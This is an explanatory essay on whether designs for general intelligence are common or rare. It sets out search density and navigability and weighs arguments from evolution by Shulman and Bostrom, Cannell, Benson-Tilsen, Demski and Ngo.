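# Are the designs that yield general intelligence common or rare? Dense and sparse solution spaces, and what evolution can tell us

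## What it means for solutions to be dense or sparse

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that performs as well as humans across nearly the whole range of intellectual work. Researchers disagree about how hard AGI is to build, and part of the disagreement is about what share of the possible designs would work. Some writers hold that working designs must be common, since evolution produced one without planning. Others hold that they must be rare, since evolution produced human-level intelligence only once in roughly four billion years. A third view is that nobody has seen enough to judge, because evolution and engineers have each tried a small, biased sample of the possible designs and may have missed whole regions where working ones are plentiful.

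These views all take their vocabulary from search in computer science, and it is easy to use loosely. "Common" can refer to how many working designs exist, what share of all possible designs they make up, or how easily a search finds one, and these measures can differ enormously for the same set of designs.

### Candidates, solutions and tries

A search space is the set of candidate designs that a search could try, such as computer programs or plans for a neural network. A solution is a candidate that meets a stated standard. The standard in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) is that an algorithm produces human-level intelligence when it runs on practically feasible hardware. The hardware condition rules out a table that lists the right response to every possible situation. Such a table would pass any test of intelligence, but no computer could store it.

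If the space holds N candidates and K of them are solutions, the density of solutions is K/N. Ventura and Brown calculate this ratio for several small domains in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, and their tic-tac-toe example shows how much it depends on what counts as a solution. The game has 765 distinct board positions, excluding impossible ones and counting symmetrical ones once. If a solution is a final position in which the player hasn't lost, 94 positions are solutions for the starting player, a density of about 12 per cent, and 47 are solutions for the opponent, or about 6 per cent.

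Density determines how long blind sampling takes on average. If every draw has the same chance K/N of hitting a solution, the first hit takes an average of N/K draws. A searcher who never repeats a candidate does better. If all N candidates are put in random order, the K solutions divide the N − K failures into K + 1 stretches of equal average length, so the first solution comes, on average, at position (N + 1)/(K + 1), a general result that *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) takes from earlier work. Avoiding repeats roughly halves the average when there is only one solution, but makes little difference when there are many. In Ventura and Brown's example of three-letter words, 1,340 of the 17,576 possible strings are valid in Scrabble, so a random typist needs about 13 tries on average. When solutions are rare, N/K draws give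 only a 63 per cent chance of finding one, and a 95 per cent chance takes about three times as many.

From here on, a space is dense if solutions make up a large enough share of it for a search to find one in a feasible number of tries, and sparse if they do not. How many tries are feasible depends on the time and computing power each one takes. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, built a system that wrote and tested tiny machine-learning programs at up to 10,000 a second on each processor core. At that rate, finding a solution at a density of one in 10^12 would take a single core about three years, and 10,000 cores about three hours. If each try were a month-long training run, a density of one in a thousand would mean about 83 years of consecutive runs.

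### Size and share are separate claims

The size of a space, N, and the density of its solutions, K/N, are separate properties, and a space can be small and dense, small and sparse, large and dense, or large and sparse. Pairing small with dense and large with sparse makes some sense, because density falls if the number of solutions, K, stays fixed while the space grows. But K usually grows too, since adding a harmless line to a working program produces another working program. Whether K keeps pace with N depends on the space.

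| Size and share | Example | Candidates (N) | Density (K/N) | Average blind tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dense | Three-letter strings that are English words | 17,576 | 7.6% | 13 |
| Small, sparse | The code of a four-digit lock | 10,000 | 0.01% | about 5,000, without repeats |
| Large, dense | Strings of 100 bits with an even number of ones | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 50% | 2 |
| Large, sparse | Books in the Library of Babel that contain only English words | 29^1,312,000 | about 10^−655,980 | about 10^655,980 |

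The lock has a low density of solutions, but its space is small enough for a patient thief to try every code, so the size of the space limits the work. A large space does not by itself make a search hard. Nobody could list all the even-numbered strings, but anyone can find one by tossing a coin a hundred times and, if necessary, starting again.

The last row comes from a Borges story about a library that holds every possible 410-page book. Ventura and Brown estimate the density of books made up of English words, in any order, from the share of five-letter strings that are words. The estimate is rough, but a more precise one would not change the conclusion. The same figures imply that the library holds about 10^1,260,000 such books, yet a reader who pulled books from the shelves at random would never see one. For the debate about intelligence, this means that evidence for many different possible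 kinds of mind is evidence about K, but leaves open what share of all designs are solutions.

### Architectures, learning algorithms and weights

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights. A search can vary the architecture, which is how the units are connected and what operations they perform. It can vary the learning algorithm, which adjusts the weights in response to data. The standard learning algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces error. Or a search can keep the architecture and learning algorithm fixed and vary the weights themselves.

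These spaces are nested, which affects what counts as a solution. We can score an architecture only by training it and scoring the trained network, so it counts as a solution only if the available learning algorithm finds good weights for it within the budget. A better learning algorithm can therefore raise the density of working architectures even though the architectures themselves haven't changed.

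One system can therefore be dense at one level and sparse at another. According to *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019), the average randomly drawn architecture in DARTS, a widely used collection of candidate architectures, performs extremely well, and how a network is trained matters more than which one is picked. But this holds only because gradient descent finds the weights, and good weights are sparse. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, take it as obvious that the chance of guessing from scratch a billion weights that behave like ChatGPT is astronomically small. Learning algorithms seem to be sparse as well, at least when the search builds them from elementary operations. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), which describes an automated search for programs that train networks, calls its search space "infinite and sparse".

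The claim that designs for general intelligence are common could therefore be true of architectures but false of learning algorithms. It could also be true of architectures only when they are trained with a learning algorithm that took decades to develop.

### Density and navigability

Blind sampling is the worst reasonable way to search. Most real searches keep the better failed attempts and change them slightly. Whether this helps depends on navigability, which is how far small improvements lead towards a solution. Even an extremely rare solution can be easy to reach if the space is navigable enough.

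If exactly one string of 100 bits, each a zero or a one, is the solution, the density of solutions is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 1.3 × 10^30. Suppose first that a string's score is the number of bits it has right. A simple search starts with a random string, flips one random bit at a time, and keeps the change unless the score gets worse. About 50 bits are wrong at the start. When k bits are wrong, a flip helps with probability k/100, so the next improvement takes 100/k tries on average. That is about 2 tries at the start and 100 for the last wrong bit. The total, 100/50 + 100/49 + … + 100/1, is about 450 tries. *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (Doerr and Doerr, 2013) proves a more exact formula that accounts for the random start and gives about 449 for 100 bits.

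If only the scoring changes, so that the full string scores one and every other string scores zero, the space, the solution and the density stay the same, but flipping a bit no longer changes the score unless it produces the solution. The same procedure now accepts every change and drifts through the space, which *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024) identifies as an unbiased random walk. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives the theorem that if the searcher learns only the scores of the strings it tries, the best strategy is to try strings at random without repeating any, which takes (N + 1)/2 tries on average. For 100 bits that is about 6 × 10^29 tries, which would take about twenty trillion years at a billion tries a second. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes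 that no hill climber or evolutionary algorithm can therefore solve the problem in reasonable time.

Most interesting problems presumably lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the 100 bits are divided into ten blocks of ten, the search earns a point for each block that is entirely right, and each try redraws one random block. The search then needs about 30,000 tries. With five blocks of twenty bits, it needs about 12 million. The density of solutions is the same in all these cases, but the number of tries rises steeply with the number of bits the search must get right together to earn a point.

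Experiments with evolving programs show the effect in less tidy spaces. Real and colleagues let a population of programs mutate and compete, and compared the result with random search given the same number of tries. On a simple task, fitting a straight-line relationship, evolution was 5 times as efficient as random search. Its advantage grew on harder tasks, where good programs were rarer, which they attributed to partial discoveries that evolution could build on. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) reports that, in a similar kind of search, the number of generations needed to evolve a working program was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the density of such programs. If the density fell a hundredfold, evolution took about ten times as long, while blind sampling would have taken a hundred times as long.

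Hill climbing has these advantages only on some problems. The "no free lunch" theorems, which Everitt and colleagues review, show that a procedure that climbs towards better scores finds the top no faster than one that deliberately descends, when averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to candidates. Simple patterns are arguably more common in real problems than in a random selection of possible ones, so Everitt and colleagues also tested an average that gives more weight to scorings a short program can generate. They found some advantage for clever search, but the average number of tries still grows in proportion to the size of the space. This is because a lone solution among identical failures is itself a very simple pattern, yet it gives the search no path to follow. They add that the constant of proportion may be so small that the result matters little in practice.

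Shulman and Bostrom describe an easy and a hard scenario for the evolution of intelligence. In the easy scenario, there are many workable algorithms and a smooth path to them. In the hard one, there are few and no path. Each scenario therefore combines a claim about density, or how common solutions are, with a claim about navigability, or whether a path leads to them. It is just as coherent for solutions to be rare with a smooth path to them, or common with no path.

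### Density depends on how candidates are drawn

The formula K/N assumes that every candidate is equally likely to be drawn. This is rarely true of real searches, so a more general definition of density is the probability that a single draw is a solution. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) uses this definition. The average number of blind tries needed to find a solution is then one divided by that probability. Some spaces require this definition. There are infinitely many computer programs, for example, so they can't all be equally likely. Programs are often drawn by tossing a coin for each bit, which halves a program's probability with every extra bit. Short programs are then much more likely to be drawn than long ones, so the density of solutions depends on whether any of them are short.

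Changing how designs are encoded can change the density of solutions without changing the designs themselves. If someone assembles books for the Library of Babel from a list of English words instead of single letters, every book will consist of English words, so the density of such books rises from practically zero to one. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* gives a less extreme example. When the programming language had two variables, about 1 in 760 possible programs did the set task. With twenty variables, about 1 in 470,000 did the same task, because the larger language allowed many more programs that fail.

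Restricting the space can also make solutions denser. Real and colleagues point out that researchers who automate the design of networks usually build their spaces from components that experts already know to be good, and that random search then does nearly as well as advanced methods. Their own space contained only basic mathematical operations, and in it even a trivial task could have as few as one good program in 10^12. But a restriction can also exclude solutions. Experts' components favour designs that resemble what experts have already made, and even the generic space of Real and colleagues could not express convolution, a technique central to image recognition, so K was zero for any design that needed it.

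For weights, Gan and Isola give an exact definition. Let θ be the weights of a network, s(θ) its score on some task, and ε a small random change to all the weights at once, drawn from a bell curve. The density at margin m is

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ],

the probability that the random change improves the score by at least m. Everything turns on θ, the point around which one draws. Gan and Isola show this with a small network that predicts how a curve continues. They made 1,000 random changes to an untrained copy, and its predictions hardly moved. Around a copy that they had first trained on many kinds of curve, the same number of random changes produced a wide variety of continuations, some of them close to the straight line that served as the test. They find a similar contrast in language models, where solutions are sparse around untrained weights and dense around those of large pretrained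 models, that is, models that have already gone through general training on a large body of text. What they count there are improvements on particular tasks over an already capable model, which is a far lower standard than general intelligence.

Solutions are dense around a pretrained model, but sampling them is easy only after pretraining, which is itself a long and expensive search for a good starting point. A well-chosen programming language or list of good components also depends on an earlier search, which researchers did in their heads. In the extreme case, a sampling method that always returns one known solution has a density of one. Saying that solutions are dense therefore means little without also saying how candidates are drawn and how much search went into finding that method.

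### Evolution as a search

Evolution varies genomes through mutation and sexual recombination. An organism grows from each new genome, and its number of descendants acts as the score, although that score rewards many things besides intelligence. The genome is closer to a recipe for growth than to a wiring diagram, because it is too small to list the brain's connections. A human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, while the brain has nearly a hundred billion neurons, so there is less than a tenth of a bit per neuron. The brain that grows from this recipe then spends years learning.

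In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) uses the biological terms for these two processes, phylogenesis for the evolution of a species and ontogenesis for the development of an individual. He groups evolutionary algorithms and research on architectures with evolution, and all the usual forms of deep learning with learning in a lifetime. Researchers who revise architectures and learning algorithms from one project to the next are then doing what evolution did, and a training run corresponds to a life. Hannun estimates that evolution took about a billion times as long as an individual's development.

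Evolution found a genome that builds brains that learn well. The density relevant to its success is the share of such genomes among those that mutation and recombination produced. That share is weak evidence of how easily one could guess the connections of an adult brain. Each try also took substantial resources. Shulman and Bostrom note that repeating the process on a computer would plausibly require simulating brain development, learning and cognition to evaluate even one candidate.

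Evolution also did not sample genomes blindly. Nearly every new genome was a slight variation on one that had already survived, so evolution's success on Earth reflects the density of good genomes close to existing ones, along with navigability and an unknown amount of luck. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, while there are about 10 to the power of 1.8 billion possible genomes of human length. With 10^40 blind draws, we can expect to hit a solution only if the density is at least around 1 in 10^40, and Baum used his figure to argue that evolution could not have worked by brute force.

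The match with AI research is loose in places. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* accepts that developers will probably use automated search to tune their systems, but objects that such a search adjusts a handful of settings inside an algorithm that people designed, whereas evolution had no designer to supply the rest. Pretraining also fits badly. It is formally learning, like what an animal does during its lifetime, but it also partly resembles the genome, because it supplies a starting point that shortens later learning. Developers routinely start a new round of training from the weights of an earlier round, whereas children do not inherit the connections that their parents' brains acquired through experience.

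## The case that working designs are common

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument from evolution in 1976, when he compared AI researchers with the first builders of aircraft. Birds, bats and insects had demonstrated heavier-than-air flight long before people managed it. He thought the existence of several kinds of intelligent animal should likewise give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order" (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom).

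The comparison with flight shows that at least one solution exists. It also suggests that solutions vary, since feathers, stretched skin and stiff membranes all make good wings, and jet aircraft fly without flapping. But there could be several working designs even if they make up a tiny fraction of all possible designs. The parallel is also imperfect, because flight evolved in several lineages and human-level intelligence in only one.

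In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument as two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Moravec and Chalmers support it by arguing that human engineering already far surpasses evolution in some areas and will probably surpass it in the rest before too long. Neither of them needs engineers to copy evolution's methods. Because intelligence evolved, we know that genetic search can produce it, but not whether genetic search is the only way or the easiest.

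### The argument from problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom split Chalmers's second premise into smaller steps and recast the whole as a claim about search. Their "argument from problem difficulty" runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
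4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. Therefore, engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

They regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth, so the dispute is about the second and third.

The term "non-hard" comes from the easy scenario, Non-hard Intelligence, in which the many simple algorithms and the smooth path lead evolution from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence on most planets that have life. If so, humans are an ordinary product of evolution. But the second premise does not follow from the first, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however few such planets there are.

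The second premise requires only that evolution succeeds reliably. It could do so even if only one algorithm worked, as long as a smooth path led to it, as with the hill climber and the 100-bit string. So even if we learned that intelligence had evolved on a thousand planets, this would show that the search is easy for evolution, but not that working designs are common.

### From evolution to engineers

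Even if the second premise is true, the third can still be false, because evolution on a planet may be able to make far more tries than any laboratory. As a simplified example, if evolution draws genomes blindly, makes 10^35 tries on a typical planet and finds solutions at a density of one in 10^30, it will succeed about 100,000 times. A million research teams that each try a million designs from the same space will have about one chance in 10^18 of finding anything. Whether a space counts as dense therefore depends on how many tries the searcher can make.

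Engineers therefore need some advantage to make up for having fewer tries. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence for such an advantage must come from outside the evolutionary argument. One could be optimistic about human problem-solving in general, or about AI researchers' talent for finding new tricks. But enough optimism makes the evolutionary argument unnecessary, since sufficiently clever engineers would solve even problems extremely hard for evolution. The argument is useful only to someone who thinks engineers can match a blind search but doubts they could do much better.

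The best outside support is a list of evolution's shortcomings. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of its selection went to other matters, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites. Improvements in intelligence often use more energy or delay maturity, so selection could eliminate a better brain. Evolution also gets stuck on designs that are better than all similar designs but far from the best, where a person might notice the problem and start somewhere else. Engineers also have electricity, so they don't need to reinvent the chemistry by which cells obtain energy.

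Carl Shulman, who co-wrote that paper, adds to the list in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023). Evolution keeps producing the same fatal mutations, even after they have killed many carriers. Gradient descent calculates which changes will help, whereas mutations are random. Evolution also loses nearly everything a brain has learned when its owner dies. If an early event such as the first cell or the first brain was a freak accident, engineers don't need to repeat it, because they already exist and are building computers.

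These advantages are real, but nobody has shown that they are large enough. Shulman and Bostrom considered a more literal plan, rerunning evolution on computers, and could not say whether such shortcuts would reduce the computing required by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

Evolution may have had advantages that AI engineers lack. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski. He thinks a strong mind needs a number of algorithmic ideas, and that evolution found them because it varied many aspects of the algorithm over an immense time and its feedback reflected how well a whole organism did. Selection can favour a mutation that subtly changes the brain even if the benefit appears only over 20 years of life. The mutation can affect mental operations that last half a second or ones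 that last five years. AI training, he argues, applies most of its pressure to single, short tasks. If so, engineers can search faster than evolution did but with poorer feedback, and their training might never reward the improvements that matter most.

Demski replies that researchers who want to make AI more capable do not need a full theory of intelligence in advance, because they can test an idea, try again if it fails and move on to the next problem when one works. He points to two changes of method at OpenAI. In 2022 the company added training on human judgements to models that had only learned to predict text, and in 2024 it introduced models that learn to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. Each change raised a limit that the previous method would have reached.

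This is fair evidence that companies can change course when a method stops producing progress. But both changes started from a pretrained language model, so they are mainly evidence about designs similar to one that already worked. Whether retrying works also depends on the odds, since it is enough if one serious attempt in ten succeeds but hopeless if one in a billion does. Demski therefore assumes in his reply that the missing ideas are fairly easy to find, which is most of what he and Benson-Tilsen disagree about. Benson-Tilsen expects them to be of a kind that most researchers never have. Demski sees no reason to think that progress will require such insights.

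### The argument from a simple design

A more direct argument for density is that the brain's design may be simple. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell observes that simple solutions are exponentially easier to find. For example, if coin tosses determine each bit of a program, a program that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely to come up.

The inherited design also has to fit into the genome's six billion bits, or about 750 megabytes, much of which deals with metabolism and organs other than the brain. Cannell describes how the remainder could be enough. Genes can specify each connection in an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, but in a large brain they can only specify modules, which grow by repeating a simple pattern. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 200 million neurons, but he sees no reason to think its genetic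 instructions are longer than those of any other module.

Cannell thinks learning fills these modules. His "universal learning hypothesis" holds that the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms during life. Only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate. He contrasts this with the view of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the mind is a collection of specialised programs, which evolution built for jobs such as recognising faces or choosing mates. The disagreement bears on how common working designs are. On their view, evolution had to find each program separately, and engineers might have to do the same. If Cannell is right, engineers need to find only one learning algorithm, which can learn the rest from experience.

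His best-known evidence is an experiment on ferrets that Sharma and colleagues published in 2000. They rerouted the nerves from the ferrets' eyes so that visual signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. This region developed the edge-detecting cells typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though less well than with a normal visual cortex. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in regions that sighted people use for vision. Other experiments found that people can learn to interpret sensory signals delivered to the tongue.

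Cannell acknowledges that some of the evidence points the other way. The same modules appear in the same places across individual brains, with only tiny differences, as one would expect if genes laid down specialised parts. Natural selection also strongly favours building in any skill that is useful in most environments. And he describes the machinery of neurons and synapses as complex, and thinks it takes up most of the genetic information available for the brain. So even if the brain relies on a single general learning algorithm, that algorithm could be hard to find. The ferret experiment suggests that one piece of cortex can do another's work, but it doesn't show how many other algorithms could have done so, or how long evolution took to arrive at this one.

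The argument from simplicity is also weaker than it looks. With 10^40 blind draws, Baum's upper figure, one can expect to hit a particular program only if it is no longer than about 133 bits, or roughly 17 characters of text. A program for building a brain is surely longer than that. Many different programs may do the same job, which would make working designs more common, but nobody knows by how much.

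A simple design is far easier to find when the search gets credit for partial progress. In the bit-flipping example with partial credit, lengthening the solution from 100 bits to 1,000 raises the number of tries only about fifteenfold, to about 6,800. Without partial credit, the extra 900 bits multiply the number of tries by about 10^271. A small genome is good news for engineers mainly if they can also reach the design through incremental improvements, and it is weak evidence that solutions are common in the space as a whole.

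### A larger primate brain

Ferrets have a flexible cortex too, so a general learning algorithm cannot be the whole explanation of human intelligence. Shulman suggests that scale explains most of the rest. He cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts a brain's neurons by dissolving it and counting the nuclei. She found that the regions of mammals' brains change in regular ways as the brains get larger, and concluded that a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. It is more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and human childhood is longer. Shulman compares these differences to training a bigger model for longer.

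If he is right, apes could evolve into humans without a new brain design, once circumstances made the benefits of a larger brain outweigh its drawbacks. A small animal with a 50 per cent chance of dying every three months has about one chance in a thousand of living for 30 months, so it would gain very little from a long childhood spent learning. Humans came to live in groups with language and technology, where there was much more to learn from others and a learner was more likely to survive long enough to use it. Human-level intelligence could then be rare because such circumstances are rare, even if suitable brain designs are plentiful.

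Part of the difference in ability between a chimpanzee and an engineer may also come from the knowledge people have accumulated and taught each other, rather than from the brain's design. Shulman describes research on human societies that were cut off from one another, which found that technology advanced faster in larger connected populations. Tasmania, which had a small population, even lost some fishing techniques.

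Evidence from within our own species gives the scaling account only modest support. Shulman cites large brain-scan studies in which brain size and cognitive ability have a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3, which means that size accounts for 6 to 9 per cent of the variation between people. This is compatible with his account, since human brains typically differ from the average by only about 10 per cent, far less than the difference between humans and chimpanzees. But it also means that brains of similar size can perform quite differently, and his account allows for harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed.

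Scaling from apes to humans would also show only that human-level designs are close to primate designs, not how hard it was to find a primate brain. The equivalent claim for AI is that engineers already have something like the primate brain and need only enlarge it. In 2023, Shulman cited the record of AI as evidence for this. He said that over the previous 15 years sceptics had named one supposedly fundamental limitation after another, and that many had disappeared as models grew. One example was the Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. This record suggests that enlarging existing designs could improve them more than critics thought, but it cannot show how many quite different designs would have improved as much.

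### Evolution as an upper limit

Shulman also uses evolution to reason about how much computing AGI might need. Benson-Tilsen responds in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), dividing the reasoning into an "inputs" argument and a "big evolution" argument. He quotes only a short passage from the interview and says it is not the complete argument. The fuller version shows more clearly how the two parts connect.

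In the interview with Patel, Shulman starts by ordering the amounts of computing that might be needed for general intelligence by order of magnitude. The low end is what a fruit fly's brain does in a minute, which seems far too little. The high end is a brute-force search like evolution's, with simple improvements that reduce the computing needed, such as selecting for intelligence the whole time. He found it very implausible that engineers could do no better than evolution did. Without other information, he would have spread his probability roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between.

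He then considered how quickly AI research was crossing this range. The computing used for machine-learning systems has grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little over half of that growth took 58 years, and the rest came after 2010. He expected the current expansion to cover about half of the remaining distance in the following ten years or so, and concluded that about half of his probability for AGI should fall in that period, assuming AGI is possible at all.

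The even spread is in effect an assumption about density and navigability. It implies that each tenfold increase in computing adds the same chance that some design within reach will work. That might be true if there are many workable designs that differ in efficiency, because the less efficient ones would become practical as computing got cheaper. If only one design works and nobody has thought of it, more computing could make little difference until someone does.

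Benson-Tilsen replies that the inputs argument is valid only if all the necessary inputs are growing. He believes that AGI also requires new ideas about intelligence as significant as gradient descent or universal computation. Such ideas depend on a few exceptional thinkers and often have to come in sequence, so adding researchers speeds them up very little. Many of the new researchers also work on similar things, and many concentrate on scaling up or varying existing ideas.

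He broadly agrees that a sufficiently large simulated evolution could find AGI, but doubts that computing is all it would take. If someone tried it, he would expect basically nothing to happen. Life would not start, or the simulated creatures would not get far beyond the abilities that the programmers had built in. One could simulate the physics in more detail, or search many artificial worlds for one in which something interesting develops, but either would take more computing. Shortcuts meant to reduce the computing needed might also remove important parts of the search space. Evolution also took a very long time, and each step had to wait for the one before. Shortening that sequence would itself require conceptual progress.

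Benson-Tilsen's objections partly miss Shulman's argument. Shulman does not propose to rerun evolution, and he puts most of his probability on amounts of computing well below what that would take. The objections still affect his conclusion, because they cast doubt on his upper limit. Suppose that limit is 20 orders of magnitude above today's largest training runs, and the current expansion in computing covers ten of them. If the probability is spread evenly across the orders of magnitude, the expansion covers half of it. If simulating evolution would take another 20 orders of magnitude, for a total of 40, the same expansion covers only a quarter. And if the missing input is ideas, the amount of computing may be the wrong measure of how far away general intelligence is.

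Benson-Tilsen also discusses a comparison with animal breeding, which he attributes to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress. Breeders get the results they want without understanding how the animals work, so perhaps AI developers can too. Benson-Tilsen accepts the example but thinks it depends on the starting stock, because breeders choose among genomes that evolution has already refined, in which useful variations are plentiful. If AI developers could mutate and recombine working simulations of human brains, he would expect AGI substantially sooner. So he accepts that solutions may be dense around a human brain, but denies that developers have anything comparable to start from. Someone who thinks large pretrained models are already good starting stock will find the comparison much more encouraging.

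### Different designs with similar abilities

If working designs are common, quite different ones should develop similar abilities when given the same data and computing power. Cannell reports that in models of the cortex, many different learning algorithms trained on suitable sensory data develop features and connections like those in the real cortex. He calls this "a computational proof of the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis", which seems too strong. If many algorithms produce the same features, we cannot infer from those features which algorithm the brain uses. But the result does support the claim that the data can determine much of what a network learns and that more than one algorithm can learn it. Randomly drawn architectures also performed well in DARTS, which likewise suggests that working designs are common. Both results concern tasks far short of general intelligence, mostly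 in vision.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a human learner encounters, suggests that small changes to a working design can save a great deal of data. Entrants changed the architecture slightly, went over the data more times and reached roughly the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. Demski had leaned towards the view that present designs are the wrong ones because they need so much more data than people do, but the challenge changed his mind. He infers that the gap reflects where companies have put their effort more than any basic limit of the design. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 was much weaker than the models they were arguing about. It is unclear whether the savings extend to much more capable models.

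Such comparisons are less informative when the competing designs have most of their parts in common. The transformer, on which most large language models are based, lets each word draw directly on the words before it. A state-space model compresses the earlier text into a running summary, and hybrids combine both kinds of layer. All of them are stacks of layers trained by gradient descent, usually to predict the next word of much the same text. If they performed equally well with the same amount of computing, that would suggest that one component can be replaced while the others stay fixed, but it would be weak evidence about designs without gradient descent or without layers. Benson-Tilsen similarly argues that even if deep learning is the right approach to AGI, that leaves almost everything about the design undecided, just as we learn very little about AGI from being told that it will be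 a computer program.

The designs in published comparisons have also been selected for performing well. Suppose researchers try 10,000 architectures, drop every one that does clearly worse than the transformer and publish the remaining ten. Those ten will have similar abilities because of how they were chosen. Someone who reads only the publications will see only designs that work, although just one in a thousand of those tried did. Even that figure would overestimate the density of working designs in the whole space, because researchers seldom try an architecture without some reason to think it will work.

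## The case that working designs are rare

Shulman and Bostrom contrast their easy scenario with one they call Hard Intelligence, in which workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path of improvement leads to human-level performance, and evolution needs extraordinary luck to find a design that works. In this scenario, only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence, so Earth is almost certainly the only one in the observable universe.

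A fairly small obstacle would produce a figure this extreme. Suppose evolution makes 10^40 tries on each planet, Baum's upper figure for Earth, and at some point has to get a stretch of instructions entirely right before any of it helps. If that stretch is about 3,450 bits long, or some 430 characters of text, the chance of success on a planet is around 1 in 10^1000. The human genome is more than a million times as long, so evolution could have advanced by small improvements for nearly the whole way and met a single obstacle of this size.

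The estimate is just as sensitive to a shorter gap. If the longest gap were 130 bits, evolution would cross it on almost every planet. Nobody has measured the gaps, and many different stretches of instructions might have worked, which would make a long gap easier to cross.

### The inference from a single origin

Animals have had nervous systems for more than half a billion years. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that about 10^19 insects alone are alive at any one time, and large brains evolved in elephants and whales as well as in apes. Yet only one lineage has done mathematics and built machines. The argument is that if good designs were common or easy to reach, several lineages should have evolved one by now.

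In a simple model, 100 lineages each have the same independent chance of reaching human-level intelligence. If that chance were 10 per cent, we would expect about ten successes, and the probability of seeing no more than one would be about 1 in 3,000. If it were 1 per cent, we would expect one success. One success in 100 therefore suggests that each lineage's chance was a few per cent or less. The model ignores that some lineage had to succeed for anyone to ask the question, and that the others may only have needed more time.

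Even taken at face value, a low success rate among lineages does not show that working designs are rare. A lineage can fail because hardly any brain design would work, or because no series of small improvements leads to one that does. In a set of slides, Shulman lists as one reading of the animal evidence that human intelligence is a hard step beyond that of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses. But a lineage can also fail because the benefits of a cleverer brain would not outweigh its drawbacks where the animal lives. In that case, the fact that general intelligence evolved only once is little evidence about brain designs.

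### Rare environments

Environments that select for general intelligence may be the rare thing, as Ngo argues in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020). He considers a type of neural network that would be generally intelligent with the right weights. He asks how much better the generally intelligent versions would score in a given environment than narrow ones, and how reliably small improvements would lead to general intelligence. On the "easy paths hypothesis", many environments strongly reward general intelligence and offer a smooth way to it. On the "hard paths hypothesis", such environments are rare, and in most others training gets stuck at specialised skills.

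Ngo illustrates the idea by imagining that another species gets a brain with as many neurons as ours, with no added weight or energy use, and that only its brain then evolves for about a hundred million years. He expects almost any species to gain skills that are useful where it lives, but he expects most never to reach advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Some animals are too solitary for communication to matter much. Others can't handle complex tools, or would soon exploit their neighbours so well that further intelligence brought little benefit.

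He also lists features of our ancestors' lives that may have steered them towards general intelligence, including large groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, long childhoods, teaching, dexterous fingers and a versatile voice. If ten such conditions were necessary, and each held independently in one environment in five, all ten would hold in about one environment in ten million. But nobody knows how many were necessary, and some probably occur together, as large groups and teaching do. The thought experiment also rests on intuition, and our own environment proves only that at least one suitable environment exists.

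AI research offers some more direct evidence. People once took skill at chess as a hallmark of intelligence, but the programs that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft were good at their own game and little else. Ngo's explanation is that training rewards a network for its score on the task, which is the same whether its solution is general or narrow. Large networks can even memorise randomly assigned answers. Researchers can train a network on many tasks at once, but never on anything near the full range an AGI would have to handle.

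Some readers of the essay replied that a lack of environments was not holding anyone back. They noted that nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator of the board, and that OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on less than one full pass through the available text. Ngo answered that his claim was mostly about the coming decades. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

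Another reader pointed out that engineers have an advantage over evolution, because an AI system can start with the writing of a species that already has language. The first animal able to speak gains little from it, since no other animal can understand, so evolution may have waited a long time for speakers and listeners to develop together. Ngo accepted the point and agreed that GPT-3 was a reason to think the environment mattered less than he had believed. He still compared GPT-3 to the game-playing programs, because it handled language well but arguably could not reason.

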